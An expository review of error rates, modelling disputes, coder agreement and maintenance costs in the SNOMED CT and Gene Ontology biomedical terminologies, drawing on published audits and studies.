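Agrawal's audit of surgical and other procedures found inconsistencies in 29% of the concepts checked, but that rate can't be applied to all procedures. A program grouped procedures whose names differed by a single word, on the assumption that procedures with similar names should have similar definitions. In 73% of the 13,202 groups, the concepts had different numbers of parents, attributes or role groups. Agrawal drew 50 of these mismatched groups at random and checked them alone. Of their 146 concepts, 42 had at least one inconsistency, most often in their parents. The sample left out groups without a mismatch, as well as the almost two-thirds of all procedures that were in no group because their names were too short for the program to consider or had no close match.

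For *Using the wisdom of the crowds to find critical errors in biomedical ontologies* (2015), Mortensen, Minty, Januszyk and colleagues had anonymous online workers check 200 of SNOMED CT's is-a relations as small separate tasks. They combined the answers statistically and had medical experts judge the same relations. The crowd identified 39 serious errors that nobody had reported before. One error classified septic shock as a soft-tissue infection, when it is a collapse of the circulation that can follow an infection almost anywhere in the body. The crowd agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, at about a quarter of the cost.

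Thirty-nine in 200 is nearly 20%, but the 200 were a chosen subset, so this is not a rate for the whole hierarchy either. The same method did much worse on the Gene Ontology. In *Is the crowd better as an assistant or a replacement* (2016), experts found 16 errors among 200 relations, but crowd workers were poor at spotting them, perhaps because they could find far less on the web about Gene Ontology terms than about diseases. The lower count is only weak evidence that the Gene Ontology's hierarchy is more accurate, because the experts and the kinds of relation were different.

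Missing relations are harder to count because nobody has a list of the ones that ought to exist. In *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe their earlier search, in which a program suggested 3,228 missing is-a relations in the March 2022 release. A physician checked a random 100 and confirmed 89. If the same share of the full list is correct, the release was missing about 2,900 relations, or fewer than one for every 100 concepts. This is a minimum, because the program could find only the kinds of gap it was designed to detect.

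In the same paper, Hao and colleagues pooled 812 missing relations that experts had confirmed in six studies of releases from 2015 to 2022. By September 2023, 368 of them (45%) were no longer missing. The editors had evidently been improving the hierarchy, though it is unclear from these figures whether they were responding to the studies.

### Thirty-eight of 58

Lee and colleagues' audit, published in October 2026, is among the most recent and has one of the highest rates. One author, who had more than ten years' experience with such work, examined 58 concepts for CT scans that Canada had added to its own edition, as of May 2025. The reviewer found at least one possible problem in 38 of them (66%).

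The kinds of problem make this figure much less alarming:

| Possible problem | Number |
|---|---|
| Concepts with the wrong definition status, such as "primitive" where the conditions were sufficient | 28 |
| Names with a necessary detail missing | 27 |
| Names worded inconsistently with similar ones | 15 |
| Concepts with missing attributes | 11 |
| Concepts with missing parents | 9 |
| Relations that were not specific enough | 3 |

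The reviewer also looked for incorrect names and relations and recorded none. The flaws were omissions, inconsistencies and wrong labels, not false statements about medicine. They can still cause problems, because a reasoner can't place anything beneath a concept wrongly marked as primitive. The sample was small and came from one country's additions, so it is weak evidence about the international edition.

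The other two authors then sorted ten of these problems into categories without seeing the reviewer's answers. All three initially agreed on six. They each put the wrong definition status in a different category: incorrect, inconsistent, or a breach of editorial rules. They reached agreement after discussion. Nobody had asked them to judge independently whether each problem was real, a more demanding test.

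### What retired concepts reveal

SNOMED CT's own records might seem to offer a better measure, because editors usually give a reason when they retire a concept. Lee and colleagues counted the reasons in the international edition of December 2025. They add up to 143,809 retired concepts, more than one for every three in use:

| Reason for retirement | Concepts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 38,888 | 27% |
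| Ambiguous | 32,800 | 23% |
| Moved elsewhere | 22,433 | 16% |
| Breaks editorial policy | 15,807 | 11% |
| Limited | 12,869 | 9% |
| Outdated | 9,041 | 6% |
| Derived from a classification | 9,011 | 6% |
| Erroneous | 2,545 | 2% |
| Meaning unknown | 415 | 0.3% |

Half of the retired concepts were duplicates or ambiguous, so keeping one clear meaning per concept has been a bigger problem than medical knowledge going out of date. Many of the duplicates may have arisen when the two older vocabularies were merged.

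SNOMED CT marks a concept "erroneous" when the component has a technical error, so the 2,545 concepts with this label are not the total number of errors. An ambiguous concept may have put wrong information into many more patients' records than a technical error did. The table also leaves out the kind of mistake that Rector and colleagues found, because editors normally correct a faulty definition and keep the concept, and SNOMED CT records no reasons for withdrawing relations.

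A large number of retirements also does not mean that quality is poor today. The total has built up over the terminology's whole life, and an organization that never looked for duplicates would retire none. Estimating quality from retirements would require knowing how long each fault had existed and how many similar faults remain.

### Checks before a release

Software catches some mistakes before they reach users. In 2017, SNOMED International published its Release Validation Framework, a set of more than 200 database scripts that check the files of each release for structural and logical problems and for breaches of the editorial rules. A script can easily detect two concepts with the same full name, for example, but it can't detect a false relation between two properly formed concepts, because that relation has the same form as a true one.

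Rector and colleagues wanted tests of the medical content too. They recommended writing a test for every problem found, adding tests for unwanted side effects, and running them all after each major set of changes and before each release. For example, a test might check that no injury to an artery of the foot appears under injuries of the pelvis. This would keep an old error from returning but would not prevent new ones.

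Software can also compare definitions with one another. Mikroyannidi and colleagues examined three portions of SNOMED CT and found that, in the worst, only 5% of the logical statements followed the pattern in its technical guide. López-García and Schulz found 852 patterns of definition in the January 2015 release, over 30% of which each occurred in only one concept. They examined 50 of these one-off patterns and found omissions, redundancy and inconsistency. An unusual definition may be deliberate, so someone who knows the medicine has to check it.

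### Three estimates for gene annotations

The error rates that audits find vary even more for facts about genes. The most discussed studies are Jones, Brown and Baumann's *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO sequence annotations* (2007), Schnoes, Brown and colleagues' *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (2009), and Keseler and colleagues' *Curation accuracy of model organism databases* (2014).

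| Study | What the researchers checked | What they treated as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Curated Gene Ontology annotations, March 2006 | Estimated from mismatches between similar sequences | 28–30% |
| Schnoes and colleagues | Stated functions of proteins from 37 enzyme families, in four databases | A function that conflicts with what experiments on the family support | Close to 0% for most families in one database; averages of 5–63% in the others |
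| Keseler and colleagues | 633 facts from two databases, on the bacterium *E. coli* and the yeast *Candida* | The cited paper does not contain the fact | 1.6% |

Jones and colleagues added false annotations at known rates and measured how much this worsened predictions of a protein's function from the most similar sequence. They used that relationship to estimate how many errors were already there, without checking individual annotations against papers. The method's weakness is that two similar proteins can have different annotations without either being wrong, because their functions may differ or researchers may have studied only one of them.

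The most useful result is that the estimated error rate was 49% for annotations where curators had inferred a function from a similar sequence, compared with 13–18% for the other annotations.

Schnoes and colleagues found a similar contrast between databases. Swiss-Prot, whose entries curators review by hand, had almost no errors for most of the 37 enzyme families studied. The other three databases relied much more on functions assigned by programs, and for ten of the families, at least one database was wrong more than 80% of the time. Most of the errors were overpredictions, in which a database gave a protein a more specific function than the evidence supported. These enzymes are unusually hard to annotate because closely related families carry out different chemical reactions. The study also covered protein databases in general rather than the Gene Ontology's annotations.

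Keseler and colleagues asked the easiest question, which is whether curators report papers correctly. They picked facts from randomly chosen gene pages and looked for each one in the paper that the database cited. They failed to find ten of the 633 facts. With a sample of this size, the true rate of such failures is probably between about 0.9% and 2.9%. A fact can pass this check even if the paper was wrong, and the check doesn't detect facts that the curators left out.

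The three results are therefore compatible. Trained curators make few mistakes when they copy a finding from a paper, but people and programs make many more when they extend the finding to related proteins. This difference matters for the current Gene Ontology because most of its 14.7 million annotations rest on indirect evidence. However, Jones's 49% figure describes annotations from 2006 and isn't a valid estimate for today's reviewed family trees, which use a different method. A new audit of those trees would be more useful than any of the three older figures.

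### Patients that a search misses

Hao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that errors in SNOMED CT's hierarchy affect results. They used American health records for about seven million people who had been ill with or tested for Covid-19, or had another acute respiratory illness. For each faulty relation that experts had confirmed, they ran a search for the broader concept and compared it with the result after correction. Here are some of their examples:

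| Search | Fault | Patients found | Patients after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis of knee | Osteoarthritis of knee missing | 47,552 | 660,907 |
| Toxic encephalopathy (brain disease caused by a poison) | Toxic metabolic encephalopathy missing | 67,908 | 192,904 |
| Traumatic blister | Infected blister of trunk missing | 29,808 | 29,885 |
| Dissecting aneurysm of cerebral artery | Dissection of cerebral artery wrongly included | 345 | 5 |

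A search for knee arthritis found only 7% of the patients it should have, because it missed those with osteoarthritis. Most researchers running that search would want these patients, and a study without them could reach the wrong conclusion about the disease. An editor might still defend the omission, since "arthritis" strictly means inflammation and osteoarthritis is mainly a wearing down of the joint. The missing blister relation, by contrast, affected 77 of nearly 30,000 people.

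The damage also tends to be smaller in broader searches, because a concept can still be linked to a distant ancestor by another route. Searches still found an average of 87% of the right patients across knee arthritis and all the broader concepts above it. Hao and colleagues report that the faults had a statistically significant effect, but significance is a poor guide to its size. A missing relation can only remove patients from a search, so even tiny losses would be significant in their test if there were enough of them.

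These losses affected research searches, and the study did not examine patients' treatment. A faulty relation could plausibly harm a patient if a hospital's warning system depended on it, but showing this would need separate evidence.

Users tolerate such errors partly because they can work around them. Researchers often check which concepts a search will include before running it. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* recommends using the hierarchy to define groups of patients, with several cautions. Old records may contain retired concepts, some with no current equivalent. Some clinicians have recorded cancers with codes meant for laboratory reports. A correct hierarchy may also not match the researcher's purpose, for example if a study of diabetes should exclude diabetes that begins in pregnancy.

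Enrichment analysis tolerates some annotation errors even when nobody checks for them. In the earlier example, a term covered 100 of an organism's 20,000 genes, and ten of them appeared in a list of 200. Suppose that 20 of the 100 annotations are false, including two of the ten. The corrected term has 80 genes and eight hits, and the result is still significant, with a p-value of about 0.014 after adjusting for 10,000 tests. The errors largely cancelled out because they inflated the term's count both in the list and among all the organism's genes.

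If the only two false annotations are both among the ten hits, the corrected value is about 0.06, and the finding is no longer significant. This could happen when a program copies one mistake to a family of similar genes and an experiment then picks out that family.

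## Whether experts agree on the model and coders on the code

An audit needs somebody who knows the right answer, but specialists have argued for two decades about what the right answer is in parts of both ontologies. They disagree about the model, meaning the basic decisions about what kinds of thing exist in a domain and how they relate. Coders disagree about which code to choose for a given phrase. Both groups should converge if the maintenance account is right, but should agree reliably only on familiar names if the naming account is right.

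### Four meanings of "part of"

By June 2003, the Gene Ontology had almost 14,000 terms but no settled meaning for the relations between them. Smith, Williams and Schulze-Kremer (2003), in *The Ontology of the Gene Ontology*, pointed out that the official guide defined "part of" as "can be a part of, not is always a part of". Curators had used the phrase for at least four different situations:

| Entry | What is true |
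|---|---|
| Membrane part of cell | Every cell has a membrane |
| Flagellum part of cell | Some cells have a flagellum, a whip-like tail |
| Replication fork part of cell | A cell contains one only at certain times, when it is copying its DNA |
| Regulation of sleep part of sleep | Regulation affects sleep but is not a portion of it |

Every cell has a membrane, but only some have a flagellum. A biologist reads the entry for each correctly without noticing this difference, but a program that treats the flagellum entry like the membrane entry will conclude that every cell has a flagellum.

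The is-a relation had problems too. The Gene Ontology classed all transport as "cell growth and/or maintenance", although a virus moving its proteins through a cell does not help maintain the cell. Because an annotation to a term also applies to the term's ancestors, a viral protein annotated with a transport term could be recorded as maintaining its host cell.

A complaint about fungi mattered less in practice. In *On the Application of Formal Principles to Life Science Data*, Smith, Köhler and Kumar (2004) objected to classing a fungal vacuole, a compartment inside the cell, as a storage vacuole, because they thought storage was a role the compartment plays rather than a kind of compartment. But they accepted that every fungal vacuole is a storage vacuole, which is all a reasoner needs.

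The 2004 paper also says that its criticism does not imply that these faults led to wrong annotations, because biologists could use their own knowledge to block bad inferences. But one of its examples suggests that they did, since many of the genes listed under a term for the immune response of invertebrates were human.

### One event, two terms

The hardest criticism concerned the distinction between functions and processes. Philosophers usually treat a function as something an object has even when idle, and a process as something that unfolds in stages. For example, a fire extinguisher on a wall has the function of putting out fires, while putting out a fire is a process.

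The Gene Ontology defined a molecular function as an action, which made it a process under that distinction. Some of its terms named neither a function nor an action, such as "structural molecule", which sounds like a thing. In March 2003, the consortium added the word "activity" to nearly all the names in the branch. But under its documentation, a function still covered what a gene product "does or has the potential to do", so a gene product could have an "activity" that it was not performing.

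The change also left the difference between an activity and a biological process unclear. The consortium described a process as an ordered assembly of functions, which suggests that functions are parts of processes, but its rules did not allow part-of relations between the branches.

Curators were still redrawing the line between processes and functions more than 20 years later. Cells attach a small chemical group called a methyl group to cytosine, one of the four bases of DNA. The ontology had a term for this process, "DNA methylation on cytosine", and another for the function of the enzyme that carries it out, "DNA (cytosine-5-)-methyltransferase activity". Both terms recorded the same event. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* reports that the consortium has retired the process term as redundant.

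The consortium now uses "process" only for a larger biological programme, and converting one molecule into another does not automatically count as one. Curators reassigned many of the affected genes to a more informative process, in which methylation helps pack DNA into a dense form called heterochromatin.

### Which criticisms the consortium accepted

Later descriptions of the ontology, including *Measuring the Evolution of Ontology Complexity* and *Advances in gene ontology utilization improve statistical power of annotation enrichment*, make it possible to check what became of the main criticisms:

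| Criticism | Later practice |
|---|---|
| "Part of" has several meanings | Accepted: it has a fixed meaning, and "has part" and "occurs in" are separate relations |
| Regulating a process is not part of it | Accepted: "regulates" was a separate relation by 2013 |
| No relations connect the three branches | Accepted: relations other than is-a now cross between them |
| Functions are really activities, so the branch should say so | Partly accepted: most terms say "activity", but the branch is still "molecular function" |
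| A term should ideally have only one parent | Not adopted: terms can still have several |

*A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* also calls the renaming of functions a partial solution. The refusal to limit terms to one parent seems right. Cimino had required multiple parents in medical vocabularies, and even the 2004 paper conceded that they make a large ontology easier to maintain.

Critics and curators also worked together. In *Relations in biomedical ontologies*, Smith, Ceusters and colleagues (2005) proposed exact definitions for the relations. The colleagues included Jane Lomax and Chris Mungall, who both worked on the Gene Ontology.

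Nobody seems to have measured how much the delay harmed users, but its effects are easy to trace. While the ontology classed regulation of sleep as part of sleep, a gene that only regulates sleep also counted as taking part in it, which could change the result of an enrichment test. Duplicate function and process terms could make a single finding look like two. When the consortium removed a duplicate, curators had to review its annotations, and researchers who repeated an old analysis could get a different list of terms.

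The consortium gained speed in return. Smith and colleagues acknowledged in 2003 that biologists had been able to start work at once and add terms by intuition, without first solving difficult problems in logic. They also noted that curators had not recorded why they classified terms as they did, a drawback that is harder to repair later and that left nobody else able to re-examine those decisions.

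### What a diagnosis code refers to

SNOMED CT has a more basic uncertainty about what kind of thing a diagnosis code names. Schulz, Cornet and Spackman found that SNOMED CT implicitly supports at least three answers. A code could refer to a disease in the patient's body, a situation the patient is in, or a piece of information, such as a statement in the record. Schulz and Cornet had shown in an earlier paper that a sentence can be true on one reading and false on another.

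Suppose that a patient breaks both bones of the lower leg, the tibia and the fibula, and a doctor records a single code for "fracture of tibia and fibula". Whether this is a kind of fibula fracture depends on the reading:

| The code refers to | Is it a kind of fibula fracture? |
|---|---|
| The injury itself | No: there are two breaks, and only one is in the fibula |
| The patient's situation | Yes: anyone who has both fractures has a fibula fracture |
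| A statement in the record | It implies a statement that the fibula is broken, but the statement may be mistaken |

If editors follow the first reading strictly, they will leave out the is-a link, and a search for fibula fractures will miss this patient. The situation reading gives the result a doctor would expect. Schulz (2012), in *ICD 11 FC and SNOMED CT*, defined a clinical situation as a phase of a patient's life in which a condition is wholly present. In logical notation, with the patient's condition written as something the situation includes:

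BothFractures ≡ Situation ⊓ ∃includes.TibiaFracture ⊓ ∃includes.FibulaFracture

FibulaFractureSituation ≡ Situation ⊓ ∃includes.FibulaFracture

By dropping one of the conditions, a reasoner can now derive that the combined code belongs under the fibula code. The same approach explains "without". A situation without a fever is a phase of life that includes no fever, whereas a disease cannot consist of something's absence.

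The people aligning SNOMED CT with ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, chose the situation reading. One drawback is that a hospital that counts situations can't tell from the count how many bones were broken. The reading also changes what ordinary names mean. Ceusters and Pengput, in *Axiomatizing SNOMED CT Disorders*, observe that the name of a cancer would then mean "having" that cancer. They propose keeping SNOMED CT's view and adding logical statements that connect it to an ontology of the diseases themselves.

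Even people who agree that a code names a disease may disagree about what a disease is. It could be a disposition (such as an allergy), a process (such as an allergic reaction) or a structure (such as a tumour). Schulz, Spackman and colleagues (*Scalable representations of diseases in biomedical ontologies*, 2011) considered this distinction sound but thought that applying it throughout SNOMED CT would take considerable effort. They proposed a way of writing definitions that can leave the choice open until it matters.

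In 2021, after hospitals had been recording diagnoses with SNOMED CT for nearly two decades, it was still an open question whether its model and that of Basic Formal Ontology, a widely used general ontology, were converging or contradictory. Schulz, Case and colleagues (2021) raised the question in *SNOMED CT and Basic Formal Ontology*, a presentation to SNOMED CT's Modelling Advisory Group.

### SNOMED CT against a general ontology

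Héja and colleagues tried to settle such questions with an outside standard. They used DOLCE, a general-purpose ontology that divides everything into broad categories such as objects and events. For concepts from SNOMED CT's January 2006 release, they checked whether each concept and its parent belonged in the same DOLCE category, and whether the link between them was really an is-a relation. They also compared each concept's main name with its synonyms and definition.

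They deliberately chose concepts that were likely to be wrong, so their study gives no error rate. Here are some of the problems they found:

| SNOMED CT entry | Objection |
|---|---|
| Smoker is a tobacco smoking behaviour finding | A smoker is a person, not a finding |
| Exacerbation of an asthma attack is an asthma | It is a stage of the illness, not a kind of it |
| Haemin is a haemoglobin | Haemin is a constituent of haemoglobin |
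| Alcoholic beverage is an ethyl alcohol | The drink contains alcohol |
| Severe asthma is an asthma finding | It should be a kind of asthma |

Whether the first two objections hold depends on the model. If the codes refer to situations, "smoker" can mean a phase of life in which someone smokes, and every phase with an asthma exacerbation is also a phase with asthma. Both is-a links are then correct.

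The other three are hard to defend under any interpretation. Beer is not a kind of ethyl alcohol, whatever a code refers to. Misplacing severe asthma could also affect research, because a search for asthma and everything beneath it would miss patients with severe asthma. A general ontology therefore helps find suspicious links, but somebody still has to decide which are mistakes.

Héja and colleagues accepted that many of these errors would matter little to doctors who only wanted to find a term. But they thought the errors made SNOMED CT unsuitable for automated reasoning, and proposed either restructuring it or building a new medical ontology. They also doubted that reasoning over about 350,000 concepts was practical. Programs such as ELK have since made it practical, but they still produce wrong conclusions if the links are wrong.

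### The argument over realism

Many of these criticisms rested on realism, the philosophical view that an ontology's terms should refer to kinds that exist in the world, independently of what anybody knows or believes. Barry Smith and Werner Ceusters led the realists in biomedicine. In 2004, Smith and colleagues drew a practical rule from this view: scientists' ignorance can't create a new kind of thing. At the time, the Gene Ontology had a term for the activity of a certain type of receptor with an "unknown ligand", meaning that nobody knew which molecule binds to it. Once somebody identified the molecule, the receptor would have to change category although nothing in the cell had changed.

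The dispute peaked in 2010. Gary Merrill argued in the journal *Applied Ontology* that the philosophical doctrine distracted from the practical work of building ontologies. Smith and Ceusters replied that Merrill had attacked views they didn't hold and had found no errors in their work. Phillip Lord and Robert Stevens compared realist and non-realist ways of describing biological experiments and concluded that realism suits some subjects but is too simple for others, where it leads to needlessly complicated models.

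Realist rules encouraged developers to separate facts about cells from facts about what researchers know, which makes entries more stable. In medicine, however, what doctors don't know often determines what they do next. A doctor who can't explain a patient's fever orders more tests, so "fever of unknown origin" is useful to record. SNOMED CT's "No known" value for allergies likewise describes what a doctor knows.

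The dispute seems to have made little practical difference for most entries. Calling the regulation of sleep a part of sleep leads to wrong conclusions whether or not kinds exist independently of human thought, so both sides have equal reason to correct it. The dispute matters mainly for entries about uncertainty, absence and plans, which are common in health records and rare in descriptions of molecules. This may be why realist advice was easier to apply in biology than in medicine.

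### Same phrase, different code

Doctors and coders rarely need a theory of disease, but they need to choose the same code for the same thing. Several studies have tested whether they do by giving people identical material to code independently. *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* (Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues, 2018) summarises two of the earlier ones. Chiang and colleagues (2006) had three physicians code medical concepts with two browsers. Andrews and colleagues (2007) compared how three professional coding companies coded concepts from clinical research.

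Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues did their study as part of ASSESS CT, a European project on whether SNOMED CT was fit for use across the EU. The project collected short extracts from medical records in six languages and had each one translated into the others. Two medically trained annotators coded the English versions of 20 extracts, which contained 231 phrases. The largest contrast is with *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* (2025), in which Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues had two rheumatologists code lists of diagnoses from hospital letters.

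| Study | Coders | Everyone chose the same code |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Three physicians | 44% with one browser, 53% with the other |
| Andrews and colleagues | Three coding companies | 33% |
| Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues | Two annotators | 29% |
| Del-Pinto and colleagues | Two rheumatologists | 73% |

The figures for three coders look worse than they are, because three people are less likely to all agree than two are. Suppose each coder independently picks the standard code with probability *p*, and coders match only when they pick it. Three coders then agree with probability *p*³, and two with probability *p*². If three agree 44% of the time, *p* is about 0.76, and two would agree about 58% of the time. Similarly, if three companies agree 33% of the time, two would agree about 48% of the time.

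Coders may still agree more often with SNOMED CT than with other vocabularies. In *Representation of ophthalmology concepts by electronic systems*, three physicians coded five published eye cases in five vocabularies. All three agreed on 44% of the concepts with SNOMED CT but only 12% with LOINC, a vocabulary mainly for laboratory tests and measurements.

### Correcting for luck

Percentage agreement can be misleading if coders would often agree by chance. *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10* reports a trial in which two coders matched 972 disease categories to SNOMED CT concepts and judged how well each pair fitted. They gave the same judgement 89% of the time. But each coder had called more than 85% of the pairs a complete match, so they would have agreed on about 77% by chance. Their actual agreement was about 12 percentage points above chance,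 only about half of the 23 points possible.

The ASSESS CT project used Krippendorff's alpha, which makes this kind of correction:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly want at least 0.8. The annotators' alpha was between 0.37 and 0.64, depending on how strict the definition of a match was. They had about 240,000 codes to choose from, so they would seldom have picked the same one by chance.

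### Why the annotators differed

Two coding experts also wrote a reference answer for each of the 231 phrases in the ASSESS CT study, after seeing the annotators' choices. Both annotators matched the reference answer on 50 phrases (22%), and neither matched it on 92. The annotators agreed with each other on 17 of those 92, so agreement between coders doesn't guarantee a correct code.

The researchers then assigned one or more causes to each disagreement:

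| Cause | Times assigned |
|---|---|
| Mistakes, carelessness or gaps in medical knowledge | 156 |
| Gaps in the coding instructions | 38 |
| The structure or content of SNOMED CT | 22 |
| Confusingly similar names | 22 |
| Ambiguous language in the text | 9 |

One annotator read "MVT qd" as a daily multivitamin, when in context it meant three cancer drugs. The researchers did not interview the annotators, so "carelessness" is partly a guess at the cause. The annotators were not required to have experience with SNOMED CT, so the results are a poor guide to what trained coders can do.

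Problems with the model were less common but harder for coders to avoid by being careful. "Malignant lymphoma" exists in SNOMED CT both as a disease and as a kind of abnormal tissue. "Blood pressure" could be a finding, something to measure, or the act of measuring. A coder may understand the text and still not know which to choose.

Better definitions could make some of these differences harmless. One annotator coded "former smoker" as "Ex-smoker", and the other combined "Smoker" with "In the past". If SNOMED CT defined an ex-smoker in terms of smoking and time, a reasoner could infer that the two codings were equivalent. But "Ex-smoker" was not fully defined, and the researchers found no disagreement in their data that logical reasoning could resolve. They had told annotators not to use SNOMED CT's own method for combining codes, to keep the comparison with other vocabularies fair, so the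 test may understate how much reasoning could help.

### What raises agreement

The rheumatologists' task was easier in several ways. They coded only diagnoses, so they did not have to choose between a disease and a type of tissue. Most lines named one condition, and both coders worked in the specialty that the letters came from. They chose the same code for 82% of lines with a single diagnosis but only 8% of those with several. The 8% figure may be based on very few cases, since the published percentages would fit a group of 12.

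Many of their differences were small. In 95% of cases, their codes were within three steps of each other in the hierarchy. A panel that included the two human coders judged about 98% of their choices good or acceptable. But even a single step can matter. One coder recorded "mild colitis", an inflammation of the bowel, as "disorder of colon". The panel rejected this as too broad, and a search for colitis would miss the patient.

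Written rules may also help. In the Swedish trial, the coders worked through three batches of categories while developing rules for choosing concepts, and the share of identical choices rose from 69% to 78% and then 83%. Practice or easier categories could explain part of the improvement. In *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders*, Varghese, Sandmann and Dugas (2018) raised agreement among six experts with a tool that suggested codes as they worked.

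### Agreeing on use without agreeing on the model

The coding studies mostly fit the naming account. People usually agree on a single, familiar diagnosis but disagree much more when they must split a complicated phrase or choose between similar codes. The Gene Ontology's revisions give some support to the maintenance account, because experts came to agree on clearer relations, though it took years.

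People can evidently use a shared vocabulary without first agreeing on its underlying model. Biologists annotated genes while the meaning of "part of" was still unsettled, and doctors can record diabetes without deciding whether it is a disposition, a process or a situation. Coders do need to agree on which code to use when the vocabulary offers several. An instruction to use the disease code for every diagnosis of malignant lymphoma would settle that choice, even if philosophers never agree on what a disease is.

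Programs need more than this, because they can't use medical knowledge to reject an absurd conclusion. The authors must at least agree on which conclusions each relation permits, such as whether a gene that regulates a process also takes part in it. They can do so while disagreeing about what the terms refer to. But if they also leave the permitted conclusions unclear, two programs can read the same record and give different answers about the same patient.

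## What upkeep costs, who decides and how fast the content changes

People have to agree again on what a code means whenever medicine, biology or the wording changes. SNOMED International pays for this work mainly with subscriptions from governments, while the Gene Ontology depends mostly on research grants. The naming account predicts that names are cheap to maintain and that adding more logic costs more than it is worth.

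### One request, from a hospital to a release

Suppose that a surgeon in New Zealand finds that SNOMED CT has no code for a new operation. A request for one goes through up to five stages:

1. The surgeon's hospital sends it to the national release centre, which manages SNOMED CT for the country. Under the New Zealand SNOMED CT National Release Centre's *Guidelines for Requesting Changes to SNOMED CT Content* (2022), licensed organisations can ask for an addition to the international edition or to New Zealand's own.

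2. The centre passes it to SNOMED International, whose editors investigate possible errors first and treat all other requests as equally urgent, according to SNOMED International's *CRS User Guide*. They can accept the request, refuse it, ask for clarification, or forward it to a national centre if it suits only one country's edition.

3. If the editors refuse, they give a reason, and the requester can appeal. SNOMED International's *US CRS User Guide* gives the final decision, where one is needed, to the Head of Terminology.

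4. A request may raise a question of general policy. The Editorial Advisory Group, a panel of outside specialists, then advises the editors. In 2015, for example, it discussed separate concepts for the left and right sides of the body. Its advice, recorded in SNOMED International's *Decisions & Recommendations*, was to relax the restrictions on them and add such concepts as users needed them, without creating every possible one in advance.

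5. Named members of staff approve each release. For the edition of 1 July 2026, Monica Harry approved the contents on 8 June and Maria Braithwaite on 10 June, according to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026). A further approval, by Rory Davidson or Kelly Kuru, is necessary only for major changes that could break users' software.

Employees therefore decide what goes into SNOMED CT, and member countries do not vote on individual concepts. The countries' representatives sit in a General Assembly, which approves the budget and strategy. A Management Board is legally responsible for the organisation, and a Member Forum advises it.

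The process can take more than eight months. Under SNOMED International's *Service Level Agreement for International CRS*, editors review requests submitted between 16 April and 13 October for a release no later than the following January. Requests sent on the closing date would wait less than three months. The organisation promises to consider at least 1,500 requests submitted by that date, apart from those it rejects, those that need clarification and those under appeal.

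A new concept may then take longer to reach a hospital. The March 2026 US edition used January's international content, according to the National Library of Medicine's *March 2026 SNOMED CT US Edition Available for Download* (2026). The United States has been publishing its edition every March and September, so an addition that just missed the January cut-off would probably reach American users in the autumn.

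Urgent additions can be much faster. SNOMED International moved from two international releases a year to monthly ones in 2022, and added content on monkeypox in that June's edition, a month after the outbreak in Europe and North America came to light.

Even so, SNOMED International acknowledges in its *Requirements for External Editors of SNOMED CT International Release* that the terminology's size can delay the changes users ask for. To address this, it lets qualified people outside the organisation write content directly once it has approved them.

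### Herbal medicine, waiting lists and alcohol

Few of the editors' decisions in 2026 depended on a scientific discovery. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT April 2026 International Edition* (2026) explains that they retired "Herbal medicine (product)" in April because its definition varies by country. A plant extract that one country regulates as a medicine may be a food supplement in another. No laboratory test could settle that difference, so an international code could not have one meaning. A national centre can still define the concept for its own country.

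In July, the editors retired 11 concepts for patients who were waiting for a procedure. They judged that being on a waiting list is an administrative matter, outside the scope of the international edition, and gave no replacement codes. A hospital that used these codes to manage its waiting lists would have to find another way to record that a patient is waiting.

The editors also reviewed more than 100 conditions caused by ethanol, the kind of alcohol in drinks. Chemists distinguish it from other alcohols, but doctors usually say "alcohol". The editors put "ethanol" in each concept's full name and made "alcohol" the preferred everyday term. This satisfied both groups without changing any patient's record.

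Another revision began when translators asked the editors to look at "ulcer", a kind of damaged tissue, and "ulceration", the process that produces it. English-speaking doctors can use the words loosely, but a translator has to decide which one a concept means. The editors changed about 121 concepts, mostly by standardising on "ulcer".

Much of the upkeep is even more routine. In January, the editors deactivated over 374,000 labels that marked names as belonging to retired concepts, partly to reduce maintenance costs. The July edition added the British spelling "sulphate" to 429 concepts. A program could presumably do most of this work once somebody had set the rule.

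One planned change suggests that formal definitions can also reduce the work. SNOMED CT has had separate concepts for parts of the fetal body. Its newer model records the fetal period as an attribute of a finding or procedure, and SNOMED International's *2026 Early Visibility Release Notifications* announces the retirement of the separate body-part concepts. Editors should then be able to describe a fetal heart problem by combining the ordinary heart concept with the fetal period, without maintaining a second set of anatomy. This is a small point against the naming account, because the added logic reduces the number of concepts that need names.

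### Thirty-six dollars a concept

In 2023, SNOMED International had an income of $13,195,098 and 364,488 active concepts, according to SNOMED International's *2023 Annual Report*. That is about $36 for each concept:

$13,195,098 ÷ 364,488 ≈ $36.20

The organisation spent $13,805,273 before tax, or about $38 a concept, which was slightly more than it received. This paid for everything it did, including software, training, conferences and administration.

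The average hides how unevenly editors spread their work, since most concepts do not change in a given year. In 2023, they added 7,965 concepts and made 11,226 concept changes. If those are separate totals, the organisation spent about $720 for each addition or change:

$13,805,273 ÷ (7,965 + 11,226) ≈ $719

This average is still crude because it combines edits that take seconds, such as adding a spelling, with work that takes years, such as revising the anatomy of the nervous system. Editors had remodelled 69.8% of that anatomy by the end of 2023.

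Both figures also omit a large part of the total cost of SNOMED CT:

| Left out | Example |
|---|---|
| National centres | The United States added 114 concepts of its own to its March 2026 edition |
| Donated content | The American healthcare organisation Kaiser Permanente supplied 1,718 concepts in 2023 |
| Unpaid advisers | Members of the advisory groups receive no fee |
| Volunteer mapping | People from four countries helped to match 6,000 concepts to the disease classification ICD-11 in 2017 |
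| Earlier work | Pathologists and the British health service had written most of the content before the international body took over in 2007 |
| Use in hospitals | Hospitals pay for software and training, and clinicians spend time choosing codes |

Kaiser Permanente's contribution alone equaled more than a fifth of the concepts added that year. It had developed the content for its own patient records, which cover more than ten million people, so the cost of writing it appears in the health system's budget.

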